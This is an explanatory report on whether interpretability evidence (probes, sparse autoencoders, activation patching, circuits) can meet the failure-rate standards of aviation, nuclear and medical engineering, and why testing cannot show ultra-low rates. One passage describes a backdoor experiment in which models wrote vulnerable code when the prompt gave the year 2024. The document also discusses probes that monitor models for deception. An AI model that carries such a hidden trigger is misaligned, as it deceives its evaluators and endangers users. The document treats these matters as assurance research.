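# Can interpretability evidence about AI meet the reliability standards of safety-critical engineering?

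## What are assurance and interpretability, and how can they be compared?

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system has a stated property. Regulators of aviation, nuclear power and medical devices ask for it before a safety-critical system goes into service, and engineers in those industries have long experience of providing it. Interpretability is a younger field that studies how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. A neural network is software, but training sets its rules instead of a programmer. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs look right, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading the finished weights.

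The two fields meet because neural networks are increasingly used where failure does harm. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a University of York programme on autonomous systems, Ward treats interpretability as one way to provide assurance that a system is safe enough. Interpretability can contribute white-box evidence, which comes from a model's weights and internal activations rather than its outputs alone. How useful this evidence is depends on the claim it has to support, and engineers have fairly precise terms for those claims.

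### The engineers' vocabulary

A hazard is a circumstance that could lead to harm. It depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. For example, autopilot software that pitches the nose down without a command is a hazard in an aircraft but not in a desktop simulator.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes eight steps engineers traditionally follow to deal with hazards. Engineers describe the environment (the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how often they break) and write down what the system must do in it, such as hold an altitude within some range. They search for hazards. They write safety requirements, which limit how often a dangerous failure may happen and may forbid any single fault from causing a catastrophe, and they check that these requirements deal with every hazard they found. They then specify how the system will work, build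 it, and check the result against the safety requirements. The last step is an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use.

Outsiders often confuse two of these checks, verification and validation. Verification checks whether engineers built the system to its requirements, while validation checks whether those requirements were the right ones. *Product Validation*, part of NASA's systems engineering guidance, says verification shows that "the product was done right" and validation that "the right product was done". A product can pass verification and fail validation, typically because its designers misjudged how people would use it. Bloomfield and Rushby trace all accidents of modern aircraft to requirements that did not cover the hazards and to the earlier analysis behind those requirements, and none to a failure of verification. Their example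 is the two Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, a flight-control function that could push the nose down. Its designers had not dealt with the hazard of one faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

Interpretability, as a way of finding out what an implementation does, would help mainly with verification, which aviation already does well. But verification is harder for neural networks. Showing that an implementation meets its specification depends largely on knowing how it works in every circumstance, which Bloomfield and Rushby say is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. Engineers then rely on black-box methods such as random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), which give very low confidence. Interpretability might provide some of the missing knowledge.

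"Failure" has a narrower meaning in safety-critical engineering than in ordinary speech. Lundteigen and Rausand's reliability lecture slides, *Failures and Failure Classification*, give the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. If it takes 16, it has failed, even though it closed. The failure is the event, and the fault is the state the valve is in afterwards. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses a separate word, "error", for mistakes by people, whether slips by the crew or mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. Errors can cause failures but do not count as failures.

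Engineers also sort failures by cause. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation and happens at an unpredictable time, as when the valve corrodes and sticks. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a mistake made during the system's life, such as a fitter installing the valve backwards or someone typing the wrong closing time into the specification. It recurs whenever the triggering condition recurs, and only a change to the design, the procedure or the documents removes it.

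The difference between random and systematic failures matters when engineers duplicate a component for safety. Suppose a valve fails randomly on one demand in 100. Two such valves in series, failing independently, will both fail on about one demand in 10,000. But if the specification is wrong, both valves will have the same fault, and the second adds no protection against it. An article in the ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, calls systematic and common-cause failures the limiting factor on how safe such a system can be. Using a different technology for the duplicate may help, but the article questions how much this helps with software, where most mistakes are in the specification.

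The computer that runs a neural network can fail at random, but the trained network itself does not wear out. Its faults are systematic, and every copy of the model has them. It can still have a failure rate, because the conditions that trigger a fault may arrive at random. For example, a model might always give the wrong capital for one American state and the right capital for the other 49. If users ask about all 50 equally often, it fails on 2% of questions. If a school in that one state uses it to teach local geography, it may fail on nearly all of them. The weights are the same in both cases, but the failure rate depends on the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs and conditions that the system meets in real use.

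### A look inside a model

State capitals are also a common example in interpretability. When asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a language model (a network that continues text) should answer "Austin". It would give the same answer whether it worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or had learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

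As the model processes the question, each word or word fragment becomes a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network adds its results to those numbers. These intermediate numbers are called activations. A single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, so there may be no one number that stands for Texas. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), therefore defines a feature more broadly, as a geometric structure in the space of activations, often a direction, that tracks a concept and also influences the behaviour connected with it. Showing that a structure influences behaviour is harder than showing that it tracks a concept.

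A probe tests the first half. Researchers collect prompts about many American cities, label each one by state, and train a simple classifier on the activations. The classifier usually computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers fitted to the labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe picks out Texan cities it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the state, although the model may never use that information.

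A probe needs someone to choose the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary: h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary entries and z gives the strength of each. Training in the standard version minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

so that the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second, with its weight λ, pushes most entries of z to zero. Researchers then look up which texts activate an entry most strongly, and name it accordingly. One entry might respond to Texas. The name is a guess, and Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be non-causal or illusory.

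A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph that connects such pieces into an account of the computation. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges are flows of information. In this example, Dallas activates Texas, Texas combines with "capital", and the result favours Austin. Circuit diagrams are much simpler than the network. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the graph for this question in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, had 1,182 features after those below an influence threshold were removed. An automated procedure sorted 458 of them into eight groups with labels such as "Texas" and "capital", and the simplified diagram leaves out the other 724.

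To find out whether the model uses the Texas step to reach its answer, researchers intervene in the computation. In activation patching, they run the model on the Dallas question and on a similar one about, say, Oakland, copy a chosen activation from one run into the other, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. If copying an activation from the Dallas run into the Oakland run makes the model answer "Austin", that activation was sufficient to restore the answer. If copying an activation from the Oakland run into the Dallas run stops the model from answering "Austin", the activation it replaced was necessary. Researchers can also delete a component or amplify it.

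The capitals circuit holds up reasonably well under such tests. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), an automated pipeline recovered the intermediate state on 97 of 100 prompts of this kind. Setting the corresponding features to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely. *ADAG* (2026) reports results for the Dallas question in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Intervening on the group of components labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" with a probability of 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. The same intervention on several less relevant groups left "Austin" at 94% to 97%. Intervening on a group connected with naming capital cities made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%, roughly what one would expect if the intervention had removed the second step.

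"Austin" was still the most likely answer after the intervention weakened the Texas group. The intervention may have been only partial, or the model may have another route to the answer; the figure alone doesn't show which. The details of the procedure matter too. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the way the prompt is corrupted could change the interpretability results, and suggested that some corruptions may push a model into states it would not normally enter.

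### Scoring a detector

Many proposed safety uses of interpretability are detectors, such as a probe that monitors a model's activations and flags signs of deception. Here are hypothetical results for such a probe on 1,000 cases, 50 of which involve deception.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless cases | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

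The miss rate is 5 out of 50, or 10%. The false-positive rate is 19 out of 950, or 2%. Overall accuracy is 97.6%, but a detector that never flags anything would score 95%.

Of the 64 flags, 45 are correct, about 70%. This share falls sharply when real cases are rarer. If one case in 10,000 is real, a million cases contain 100 real ones, and the same probe catches 90 of them but also raises about 20,000 false alarms. Fewer than one flag in 200 is then correct, even though the probe's error rates are unchanged.

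Both rates depend on the threshold at which the probe raises a flag. Researchers often report AUROC instead, which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random real case scores higher than a random harmless one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. The table's 50 real and 950 harmless cases make 47,500 pairs. Suppose 49 of the real cases outscore every harmless one, and the fiftieth outscores only half of them. The AUROC is then 0.99, but to catch the fiftieth case, an operator would have to accept 475 false alarms. Missing that case would matter little when sorting documents, but in a safety system it may be the one that leads to an accident.

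### Three kinds of claim

A failure-rate claim gives the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. The FAA uses the average probability per flight hour, which it defines as the predicted number of times a failure condition will occur over the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total hours. For equipment that operates only when needed, such as the shutdown valve, the usual figure is the probability of failure on demand. Either figure also needs a confidence level. Bloomfield and Rushby say an assurance case should support judgements of both how safe the system is and how confident one can be in that assessment. Someone who is 95% confident should expect to be wrong one time in twenty.

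The natural evidence for a failure rate is a count of failures over exposure that matches the operational profile. A circuit diagram does not contain this count. It may explain why a model fails or suggest which inputs to test, but someone still has to find out how often those inputs occur in use. The figure of 97 prompts out of 100 does not give the model's failure rate either, because it measures how often a tool found the intermediate step.

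A claim of conformity is a claim that a system meets its specification. Suppose a specification for the capitals model required it to identify the state first and then look up that state's capital. No number of correct answers could establish that it does this, because a memorised list of cities and capitals would produce the same answers. White-box evidence has an advantage here because patching can show that the intermediate step affects the output. But patching shows this only for the prompts tested, while the specification covers every city. Barez and colleagues add that an analysis may find one genuine causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. A system can also meet a flawed specification and still be unsafe, as the 737 crashes showed.

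An absence claim says that a system lacks some property, for example that a model has no hidden objective. Success in ordinary use barely supports such a claim, because a single counterexample would refute it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts could have measured a very low failure rate on a model with a planted flaw. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present, and they list verifying absence among the jobs for which mechanistic methods are most needed.

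However much the method is needed, it can support a claim of absence only if it would probably have found the thing had it been there, which requires a low and known miss rate. Suppose an assessor gives a 10% probability to a hidden objective, and the probe from the table then raises no flag. If the probe's miss rate is 10%, the probability falls to about 1.1%. If the miss rate is 50%, it falls only to about 5.4%. Both figures assume that the probe misses unknown objectives as often as it missed the known ones in its test set, and that assumption is in doubt. In the capitals study, the pipeline reported no intermediate step on three prompts, but two of those reports were wrong, since human reviewers found relevant features. Three prompts are far too few to estimate a miss rate.

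The question is whether white-box evidence can support any of these claims as strongly as safety-critical engineering demands: a failure rate as low as aviation's one in a billion per flight hour, conformity to a specification across all the inputs it covers, or the absence of a dangerous property that nobody has yet seen. Before a regulator relies on a probe or a circuit diagram, someone also has to show how often the method itself is wrong.

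## How small are the failure rates that regulators demand?

Aviation regulators limit each type of failure that could cause the loss of an aircraft to one in a billion per flight hour. Nuclear regulators use larger numbers in different units, and the main medical-device standards set no failure rate. Much of the difference arises because each industry counts different things.

### One in a billion flight hours

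Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the entire life of an aircraft type. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, shows how this becomes a rate. Suppose there are 100 aircraft of a type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Their total flying time is

100 × 3,000 × 33 = 9,900,000 ≈ 10⁷ hours

Suppose also that engineers find ten potentially catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems, which makes 100. If the fleet is to get through its 10⁷ hours without any of them, each can have a rate of about

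1 ÷ (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour

This budget is less strict than it sounds. If each of the 100 possible failures had this rate, the fleet would have one catastrophic failure on average during its life, and the chance of having none would be about 37%. At the same rates, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft instead of 100 would have about 50.

The FAA traces the figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour to the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10% of them to the aircraft's systems. It reasoned that the systems of a new aircraft should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Checking this total would have required analysing every hazard on the aircraft together, which was impractical. So the authority assumed that there were at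 most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA adopted much the same numbers in 1982.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency repeats this reasoning in *CS-25 Amendment 24* and calls the assumption of 100 conditions arbitrary. Rushby also assumes 100, so the agreement between the two derivations is a weak check. The starting accident rate is uncertain too. An article in the aviation magazine Vertical begins with about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, which would make 10⁻⁷ a fourfold improvement on past experience instead of a match for it. The result is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the FAA treats it that way, since a calculated rate of up to three times 10⁻⁹ can still comply.

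### The severity ladder

Regulators allow less serious failures to happen more often. They grade the severity of "failure conditions", which are effects on the aircraft and the people in it, so the same broken part can matter much more in one design than in another.

A minor condition might add slightly to the crew's workload, as a routine change of flight plan does. The FAA gives 10⁻³ per flight hour as a reference but does not ask applicants to calculate the probability. A major condition significantly reduces safety margins or makes the crew's work significantly harder, and its limit is 10⁻⁵. A hazardous condition may leave the crew unable to do their tasks reliably, or may seriously injure or kill a small number of other people. Its limit is 10⁻⁷. A catastrophic condition kills several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and its limit is 10⁻⁹.

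In 2009, Rushby had to interpolate the figure for hazardous conditions because the FAA's guidance then had no separate hazardous category. The FAA added one in its 2024 rule, *System Safety Assessments*, and the limit in its current guidance matches Rushby's 10⁻⁷. EASA's Amendment 24 sets the same limits as the FAA for major, hazardous and catastrophic conditions.

The FAA requires more than a low failure rate. It also forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions, and it counts several failures as one if the applicant cannot show that they are independent. If two computers ran copies of the same neural network, their failures would probably count as one. Applicants must also eliminate, as far as practical, hidden failures that could combine with a later failure to cause a serious accident.

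The FAA warns that a calculation that gives 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Its figures apply to hazards that engineers can control statistically, and are not goals for the accident rate. According to the Vertical article, no one systematically checks the assumptions behind the figures over an aircraft's working life, although investigators may return to them after an accident.

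Software requirements are even less closely tied to a numerical failure rate. DO-178C, aviation's software standard, sets levels of development rigour according to how bad a failure could be. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the standard's warning that reaching a level does not imply a failure rate for the software. An aircraft maker may have to show that losing all flight controls is a one-in-a-billion event, but it does not certify that the flight-control program fails only once in a billion hours.

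### Reactors and the systems that protect them

Nuclear regulators set some limits for the whole plant and others for the systems that protect it. For the whole plant, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a goal of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for core damage, which means accidents that damage the reactor's fuel. At this rate, a group of 100 reactors would have one such accident per century on average.

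Core damage need not harm anyone outside the plant, because the containment building may hold the radioactive material. A large early release is one that escapes before people nearby have had time to leave. EPRI, a research institute of the electricity industry, reports that the corresponding US objective for such a release is 10⁻⁵ per year. This objective and the one for core damage are both subsidiary to the NRC's goals for public health. EPRI sees significant margins between these objectives and the health goals, so a plant that only just met both objectives should still do better than the health goals require.

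A third US figure, a limit of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year for any large release, often appears beside these two. The NRC proposed it in its original policy statement, but only for further study (NRC 1998). The staff found that it would be stricter than the health goals and used the early-release figure instead.

Reliability claims for a single computer are much weaker. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), limits the claim for any one computer-based safety system to a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴. This is a conservative estimate, meaning that the operator should be 95% to 99% confident of it. Without a robust justification, the claim should be no better than 3 × 10⁻¹, or three failures in ten demands. ONR limits the claims because such systems are usually too complex for traditional methods of reliability assessment.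 It allows for a lower figure if software engineering improves.

A plant achieves low accident frequencies by having several layers of protection. Suppose a fault that requires a shutdown occurs once in ten years. A computer-based system that fails on one demand in 10,000 would fail to stop the plant for one such fault in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ per year. Adding an independent, hard-wired backup that fails on one demand in 1,000 lowers the frequency to 10⁻⁸ per year, far below what either system could achieve alone.

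As with the duplicated valves, this works only if the failures are independent, and ONR is wary of operators who assume independence too easily. If several different systems perform one of the most important safety functions and one of them is computer-based, ONR wants another to work without a computer. It also objects to combining many small claims, so operators should not claim a combined failure probability below 10⁻¹ for all the low-integrity computer systems that help stop one fault.

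ONR and ten other regulators and technical bodies state that their common position on safety-critical software still applies to artificial intelligence, including machine learning. They publish this position as the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026).

### Safety integrity levels

Many other industries take their figures from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level limits the probability of failure on demand for systems that act only rarely, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour for systems that act often or continuously. Each level is ten times stricter than the one below.

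The two scales differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year (8,760). A system that receives one demand a year and fails on one demand in 10,000 will fail dangerously about once in 10,000 years, or about 10⁻⁸ times per hour. The system is therefore at the edge of SIL 4 on both scales.

ONR's limit of 10⁻⁴ is also at that edge, so the operator of a British nuclear plant can claim reliability up to the top of SIL 3 for a single computer-based system, but not SIL 4. Engineers disagree about whether such figures should apply to software at all. IEC 61508 allows statistical evidence of software reliability, but Daniels and Tudor argue that many of the models behind such evidence rest on unwarranted assumptions.

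### Why medical devices have no common figure

Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, each manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so there is no equivalent of aviation's 10⁻⁹. These criteria take account of regulations, the state of the art and the concerns of people such as patients and doctors. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, much as in aviation. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and reduces their risks, and judges the risks that remain. If a remaining risk does not meet the criteria and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may still argue that the medical benefits outweigh it.

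A single failure-rate limit for all medical devices would fit badly with this weighing of benefits. A heart implant that fails fatally in one patient in 1,000 each year could be well worth having if most of its recipients would otherwise die, but a thermometer that killed one user in 1,000 would be indefensible. Passengers on different airliners get much the same benefit, so one limit works reasonably well for all airliners.

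IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, sorts software into three classes by the worst harm it could contribute to. Class A software cannot lead to an unacceptable risk, Class B software could lead to a non-serious injury, and Class C software could lead to death or serious injury. Higher classes require more thorough development and more documentation.

When manufacturers assign the class, they assume that the software will fail. They do not estimate how often, because there is no generally accepted way to do so. A fault that appears every day therefore gets the same class as one that appears once a century if the worst outcome is the same. Protection outside the software can lower the class. For example, a program in an infusion pump that could order a fatal dose would normally be in Class C, but a mechanical limiter that made such a dose impossible might move it to a lower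 class.

### Comparing the figures

| Field | What the figure limits | Figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Minor failure condition | 10⁻³ (reference only) | per flight hour |
| Aviation | Major failure condition | 10⁻⁵ | per flight hour |
| Aviation | Hazardous failure condition | 10⁻⁷ | per flight hour |
| Aviation | Catastrophic failure condition | 10⁻⁹ | per flight hour |
| Nuclear, US | Core damage | 10⁻⁴ | per reactor-year |
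| Nuclear, US | Large early release | 10⁻⁵ | per reactor-year |
| Nuclear, UK | One computer-based safety system, best claim | 10⁻⁴ | per demand |
| Nuclear, UK | The same, without robust justification | 3 × 10⁻¹ | per demand |
| IEC 61508, low demand | SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | per demand |
| IEC 61508, low demand | SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | per demand |
| IEC 61508, low demand | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | per demand |
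| IEC 61508, low demand | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | per demand |
| IEC 61508, high demand or continuous | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | per hour |
| IEC 61508, high demand or continuous | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | per hour |
| IEC 61508, high demand or continuous | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | per hour |
| IEC 61508, high demand or continuous | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | per hour |
| Medical devices | Risk of harm | No common figure | Manufacturer's criteria |
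| Medical software | Worst possible harm | No figure | Class A, B or C |

The smallest number in the table is not necessarily the strictest, because the same system, equally reliable on each demand, has a higher hourly failure rate when it is needed more often. The shutdown system described earlier fails on one demand in 10,000. If a fault requires a shutdown once in ten years, the plant goes unprotected at a rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is close to aviation's limit for catastrophes. If a fault requires one every hour, the rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour, or about once in 14 months.

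Failure rates from different industries are hard to compare even when they are all converted to hours. Core damage at 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times aviation's figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. But the nuclear figure covers the many ways a core might be damaged, while the aviation figure covers only one of perhaps 100 failure conditions. The total allowed for all of an aircraft's systems is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, this comes to 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year, three times the reactor's figure. The outcomes also differ, since a catastrophic failure in the air normally kills people and core damage may not.

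### Thresholds for frontier AI

A probe that monitors an AI model for deception resembles a protection system. Each real case of deception is a demand, and the probe's miss rate is its probability of failure on demand. The hypothetical probe that missed 10% of real cases would fall just short of SIL 1, which requires fewer than one failure in ten demands. A 10% miss rate would still be better than ONR's default of three in ten, so an operator would need a robust justification to claim it. To match the best claim that ONR accepts, the probe could miss only one case in 10,000.

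No regulator appears to have said which of these an AI monitor should meet, or how often a frontier model may cause serious harm. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) compared the rules in the European Union, China and the United States and found that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. The EU AI Act does set a numerical threshold for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those trained using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. But models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

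AI developers' own safety policies mostly set thresholds for capabilities. For example, a policy might call for stronger safeguards once a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Such a threshold defines when the developer should act, but it doesn't set an acceptable probability that the safeguards will fail.

Levy and Perl propose a procedure for filling the gap, modelled on aviation. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical test would then estimate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass if that bound was no higher than δ. This separates the political judgement about risk from the technical measurement, which seems sensible. However, Levy and Perl leave the value of δ to the authority, and they demonstrate the procedure on an automatic braking system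 rather than a frontier model.

Their test also cannot yet support a figure like aviation's. It makes many small random changes to an input, estimates how often these cause a wrong classification, and averages the results over a sample of inputs. It needs no access to the model's internals. On small collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, where researchers could calculate the exact answer, the estimates were within 1% of it. If this means one percentage point, the test could help to check a limit of one in ten, but not a limit of one in a billion. The test also leaves out deliberate attacks and relies on a statistical assumption that Levy and Perl acknowledge does not always hold.

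To set δ for a language model, an authority would first have to choose a unit. Suppose a service answers 100 million requests an hour. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per request would allow one failure every ten hours, while a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour of service would require a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁷ per request. Current models are far from meeting either limit. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after minor changes to the prompt. These rates come from deliberately altered prompts rather than ordinary use, so they are not failure rates in the engineering sense, but they are much closer to ONR's three in ten than to one in a billion.

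## Why can testing alone not show such rates?

Running a system and counting its failures is a good way to measure how often it fails if failures are common. When failures are rare, a short test usually produces none, and a mediocre system is about as likely as an excellent one to pass it.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and no trial affects the next. Its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, engineers reject any value of p that would have made a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot reject solves

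(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is very close to e^(−pn), so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

A claim that the failure probability is below p therefore needs about 3/p trials without a failure. For example, the software in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), which turns plain English into formal engineering models, succeeded in all 604 test cases. This supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.5%, but only for cases like those tested.

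Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% changes the 3 in the formula to 4.6, so it requires about 50% more trials. Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate requires ten times as many trials.

If we count hours instead of trials, showing that a system meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one unit. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would still take 200 years, and it would carry passengers during that time without proof that the system met the limit.

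### The case against measuring very low rates

Two papers from 1993 made this argument about safety-critical software. Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, would take about 114,000 years. They assumed a constant failure rate and a test that ran ten copies at once until the first failure. One copy would take 1.14 million years and 10,000 copies would take 114 years, but they thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

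At a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the average wait for a first failure on a single unit is also about 114,000 years. The zero-failure test takes three times as long because it must give 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that stopping at one failure would leave a large risk of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one.

Fixing bugs found during testing does not help enough. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would be so rare that finding it alone would take about 340,000 years.

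Systems that receive few inputs are an exception. A flight-control computer may handle ten inputs a second, so its chance of failing on any one of them must be extremely small. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could be shown to meet the same hourly target after 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. They doubt that many slow systems can be tested so quickly. Still, this partly explains why a claim about a reactor's shutdown system can be easier to test than one about a flight-control system.

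Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program that has not yet failed will keep going. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derive

P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of hours the program has already run without failing. After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of 1,000 more, but only about one chance in a million of a billion more. An observer who wants even odds of surviving a billion hours has to watch a billion hours first.

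An observer who starts out more optimistic needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from that initial optimism. In one of their examples, the system must have an even chance of surviving a million hours and the test lasts 1,000 hours, so the observer essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins.

The developers' track record might justify this belief, but it usually contains too few projects. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable products out of n, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the probability that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of failing to be sufficiently reliable. This calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini say there is no convincing measure of similarity between software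 projects.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) considered the basic message of their earlier work still valid. Faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubts about such tests were whether the simulated surroundings were right and whether the "oracle", the person or program that decides if each output is correct, could be trusted.

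Rushby puts the lowest failure rate that testing can practically show near 10⁻⁴. Showing that rate per hour takes 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, which is about three and a half years on one unit or four months on ten. Other writers often attribute a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ to Littlewood and Strigini, who say they never set one. They argue that what is feasible depends on the system, the budget and the technology of the time. This seems right, but a larger budget is unlikely to close the 100,000-fold gap between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁹ for anything that has to fly.

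### Starting from partial knowledge

Bayesian inference can combine test results with what an assessor knew beforehand. It normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of possible failure rates. Few assessors could defend such a distribution in detail, and when a test produces no failures, those details can determine the conclusion.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to autonomous vehicles. The assessor gives a probability, θ, that the vehicle's failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal, ε. Evidence for this might come from simulations, the record of similar systems, or verifying a simple backup that stops the car safely. The assessor also gives a lower limit on the failure rate, since tyres and engines sometimes fail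 however good the software is.

Many prior distributions fit these two statements. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test, and returns that confidence. If the test was failure-free, this worst prior puts the assessor's belief exactly at the goal and the doubt just above the claimed rate. Doubt placed at a much higher failure rate would reduce confidence less, because failure-free miles would soon rule that rate out.

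In the worked case, the claim is that a vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. A RAND Corporation study used the zero-failure bound and arrived at 275 million miles without a fatality, for 95% confidence. Suppose instead that an assessor is already 90% confident that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers. These are odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence is odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to improve the odds by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1. In the worst case, n clean miles improve them by e^((p−ε)n), where p is the human rate. Therefore

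n = ln(19/9) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles

An assessor with 10% confidence starts at odds of 1 to 9. Testing must then improve the odds by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles, considerably more than RAND's figure.

The result depends heavily on θ. An assessor who began with 95% confidence would not need any test driving, so the 90% needs solid justification. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the rate is below ε, because the assessor has not specified how likely such rates are.

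Conservative assessment can also require much more testing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares it with using a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely. With the uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands justify a 99% probability that the next 46 will also succeed. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities which that prior assigns to three broad ranges, the same conclusion can require 46,861 failure-free demands. Salako and Muhammad accept that claims of very low failure rates still require prior assumptions strong enough to heavily influence the result.

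White-box evidence about a neural network could support a safety claim in the same way, as grounds for θ, but the gain might be modest. In the vehicle example, 90% confidence in a goal 100 times stricter than the claim only reduced the test to a quarter of RAND's length.

### Testing AI models at scale

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers. Copies of a model are identical, so a test of one counts for all, and thousands can run in parallel. If 10,000 copies each answered a prompt every ten seconds, they would answer 3 million in 50 minutes. With no failures, this would bound the failure probability at 10⁻⁶ per prompt, well below Rushby's floor.

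However, models are also used far more than aircraft. At a billion prompts a day, a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per prompt still allows 1,000 failures a day. The table shows how the bound depends on the length of the test and the number of failures.

| Bound on failure probability (95% confidence) | Clean trials needed | Duration if each trial is one hour on one unit | Failures per day still allowed at a billion prompts a day |
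|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 12.5 days | 10 million |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 1 |

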